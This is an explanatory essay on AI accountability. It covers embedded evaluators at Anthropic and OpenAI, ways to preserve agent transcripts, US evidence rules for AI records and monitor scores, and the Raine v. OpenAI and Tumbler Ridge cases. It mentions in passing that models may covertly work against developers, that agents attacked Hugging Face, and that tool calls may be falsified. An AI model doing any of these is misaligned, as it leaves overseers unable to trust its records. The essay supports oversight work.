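Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some material could help attackers and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. This is a good reason to limit publication, but a weaker one for withholding the material from investigators who have promised confidentiality. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, made this point in a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, arguing that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property.

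Security is a more serious concern, since every outsider with access gives an attacker another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Keeping the data on the company's premises reduces this risk. But METR could not recheck some details after it left OpenAI, so a company that requires the data to stay on-site should keep the investigators' workspace open until they publish.

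Privacy matters most when transcripts contain customers' conversations. Anthropic excludes customer data from what METR can see. That is reasonable for a general assessment, but if an agent had harmed a customer, the exclusion would keep the main evidence from investigators. They could instead work from a masked copy and ask for particular passages in full.

Companies also have reason to fear that a candid report will help the people suing them. After customer data was stolen from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. The bank argued that the report was confidential legal work, but in 2020 a federal court ordered it to give the report to customers who were suing. An AI company with the same fear could investigate less or write less down. A law could reduce this incentive by protecting investigators' conclusions while leaving the underlying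 transcripts available to injured people.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. The two companies have since offered quite different terms.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers computers, office space and internal tools on October 15. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks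 the redactions were justified.

Anthropic's other arrangements are less independent. Evaluators on the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic also pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

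OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.
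- Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes its right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential.
- Transluce will spend six weeks from early December on OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to many past transcripts.
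- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organization's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it could not publish a report on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the unredacted findings.

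Apollo's terms make written records especially important. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says it cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that colleagues knew about a message board in May and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal, but it would need a transcript, alert or message from that time to publish the claim.

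Outside assessors may be unable to read a developer's internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

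Employees may also hesitate to speak. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, but OpenAI disputes this.

Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to meeting its pledge. But both programmes are voluntary, and neither company has to let the evaluators stay after an embarrassing finding.

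### Five ways to limit the company's control

| Remedy | What the company could no longer do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints lodged with a third party | Alter a stored transcript without detection | Choose which transcripts to show |
| Copies in escrow | Lose or delete the only copy | Leave actions out before making the copy |
| A right to query the full dataset | Choose the sample | Fail to record an action |
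| A public list of redactions | Hide how much it removed, and on what grounds | Withhold the content |
| An independent accident investigator | Set the questions, the period and the terms | Keep poor records before the accident |

In escrow, an independent custodian holds a copy of a record and releases it only under agreed conditions. The harness could encrypt each transcript and send it to the custodian as soon as the run ends. The company could not destroy that copy. If the key were split among the company, the custodian and a regulator, any two of them could open the transcript, but none could open it alone. Storing a year of text would cost little by the earlier estimate. Escrow of model weights is riskier, because a thief who obtained the weights and the key could run the model. An encrypted copy of the weights, kept on the company's premises under joint control, is safer.

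A right to query the records would have helped METR most, because OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left out most of the relevant activity. With such a right, investigators would write the search rule themselves and run it on all the stored records. The company could keep the text on its own machines and release only counts, a random sample and the matching transcripts.

In US courts, a party that withholds a document as legally privileged must describe it well enough for the other side to challenge the claim. An AI company could similarly publish the length and category of each passage it redacts, and the reason for the redaction. If it also published a salted hash of each passage, a judge could later check that the company had produced the original.

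Aviation offers the strongest model. After a serious accident in the United States, the airline must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and the maintenance records until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody or releases them. The NTSB leads the investigation and can issue subpoenas. Airlines and manufacturers contribute expertise, but they may not send lawyers as their representatives. Federal law bars the board's reports from lawsuits for damages, though injured people can use the facts its investigators collected.

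An AI version of the board would need a threshold for which cases are serious enough to investigate, because METR had documented 44 incidents across the industry by May 2026. It would also need a standard recorder, like an aircraft's. A public body would still depend on developers' knowledge, as the board depends on manufacturers', but it could decide when to investigate and what to ask, which METR could not. Audits such as those Illinois will require are useful between incidents, but they follow a yearly schedule.

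Creating such a body would take legislation. Companies could already adopt checkpoints and a right to query, which would prevent undetected changes and biased selection at fairly low cost.

### How a US court treats the records

Suppose a thief uses one of the old passwords from the invented coding agent's run to steal a client's data, and the client sues the firm in federal court. The court won't reject the transcript merely because the firm held it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a record needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. The other side can still argue that someone altered it, and the jury decides how much to trust it.

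The court must also consider hearsay, which is a statement that a person made outside the trial and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts usually exclude hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. A timestamp that the harness generated automatically is generally not hearsay, since no person stated it. The party offering it must instead show that the system produces accurate results, and an obvious way to challenge that would be to point to falsified tool calls. A chain of thought is harder to classify, because a machine wrote it but it reads like testimony.

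The reviewer's note, "no sign that the agent used the passwords", is a person's statement. The client can use the note against the firm, because a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them. The firm would need an exception to use the note in its own defence. Rule 803(6), the business-records exception, admits a record if:

- someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information, at or near the time;
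- the firm kept it in the course of a regular activity, and making such records was its regular practice;
- a custodian, another qualified witness or a written certification establishes these facts; and
- the opponent does not show that the source or the circumstances make it untrustworthy.

A note that the reviewer wrote within minutes of reading the transcript, as part of her normal work, should qualify as a business record. A report that the firm wrote weeks later to defend itself probably would not. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a railway use its driver's statement about a crash as a business record, because the railway took such statements mainly for litigation.

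Since 2017, two further rules have made it easier to prove that electronic records are genuine. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify in writing, instead of testifying, that a system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows the same kind of certification for copied data, usually based on a comparison of hashes. The evidence custodian could certify that the transcript in court has the same hash, c806, as the copy made at 09:43:25. The other side must receive notice and a chance to inspect the record. But the certifier can be a company employee, and matching hashes prove only that the copy is exact.

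If the firm has lost the transcript, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies. It covers irreplaceable electronic information that a party should have preserved for litigation but lost by failing to take reasonable steps. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge must find that the firm meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable to the firm, or deciding the case against it.

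Careless deletion is therefore much safer for a company than deliberate deletion, and routine deletion before anyone expects a lawsuit usually brings no penalty. Rule 37(e) also covers only information that once existed, so it does not penalize a company that never logged its agents' actions, although its opponent then has even less evidence.

### Evidence that a machine interpreted

A monitor's score of 0.91 is a judgement, unlike a timestamp. If a human expert gave the same opinion, Rule 702 would require it to be based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods that were reliably applied to the case. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same tests when a party offers machine-generated evidence of this kind without an expert, but would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

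The federal courts' rules committee published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. The rule still needs further approvals and, on the normal schedule, could not take effect before December 1, 2027.

Many findings about the Hugging Face attack, such as the motives that an AI model assigned to the agents, depend on this kind of evidence. A court applying Rule 702 would want to know how often people had checked the model's labels and how often the labels were wrong. Rule 702 would not apply to the transcripts themselves, so a party would often do better to offer the relevant passages than an AI summary of them.

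These are federal rules. California's courts, where both Bonta's lawsuit and *Raine v. OpenAI* began, apply the state's own evidence code, which has a similar exception for business records.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. They also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

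If OpenAI stored those scores at the time, they are strong evidence that its software detected a growing danger, but they would not show that any employee knew. The parents could also have produced the scores later by running their son's chats through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to developers. OpenAI's internal logs would settle this if they contain the original scores, the version of the tool and the threshold for action. The threshold matters because a system that acted only on scores above 90 percent would not have responded to 354 of the 377 messages.

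The complaint also contains evidence that the tool was unreliable. The parents allege that it scored the last photograph their son sent as zero, though a person would have recognised the image as a sign of immediate danger. This weakens any claim that the scores measured his risk accurately, but it supports the claim that OpenAI should not have relied on scores for single messages when the pattern over months was clear.

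OpenAI denies responsibility. In its November 2025 answer, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards, and that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Both sides are relying on parts of the same long record, so a fair reading requires all of it, including what ChatGPT wrote directly after each suggestion to seek help.

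The complaint does not identify a reviewer who read the flags and decided to do nothing. If no one did, the human decisions that matter came earlier, when staff chose what a flag would trigger. In an amended complaint, the parents allege that in 2024 and 2025 OpenAI relaxed its rules for conversations about suicide. The chats cannot show who approved those changes or what risks they considered. That evidence would be in approval records, test results and internal messages, which the family can obtain only from OpenAI. These remain allegations, and the flags alone do not establish that OpenAI caused the death.

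### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal then reported, and OpenAI confirmed, that the company had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months before the attack without telling the police. Other claims about the decision have weaker support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated tools and investigators identified the account in June 2025, and OpenAI banned it | OpenAI's own statement |
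| OpenAI considered telling the police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm | OpenAI's own statement |
| About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some urged leaders to contact the police | The Wall Street Journal's reporting |
| Employees identified an imminent risk and recommended contacting the police, but leaders refused | Allegation in a civil claim by the family of a wounded girl |
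| A report to the police would have prevented the attack | Not established |

In *Raine*, it is still unclear whether any person saw the flags. Here OpenAI accepts that people reviewed the account and made a decision. The ban shows that they thought the account broke the rules, but a user can break the rules on violent content without planning an attack. To judge the decision, a court would need the chats as the reviewers saw them, the wording of the threshold in June 2025, each recommendation, and the name and reasons of whoever made the final choice. If the file showed that reviewers had called the risk imminent, OpenAI's explanation would be hard to defend. If it showed that they had considered the threshold carefully and found no plan, there would be a stronger case for criticizing the threshold than the reviewers' decision.

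After the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its criteria and would have referred the account to the police under the new ones. Altman later apologised for not alerting them. Neither statement establishes that the original decision was negligent, because British Columbia's Apology Act prevents a court from treating an apology as an admission of fault, and the new criteria show only how OpenAI would handle such an account after the attack. A record from June 2025 would be much better evidence of what its staff knew and why they decided as they did.

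OpenAI also discovered after the attack that the attacker had opened a second account. Even a complete file on the first account could therefore omit what the attacker did next. Investigators would need to know what OpenAI did to detect a return after the ban, and whether the second account produced any flags.
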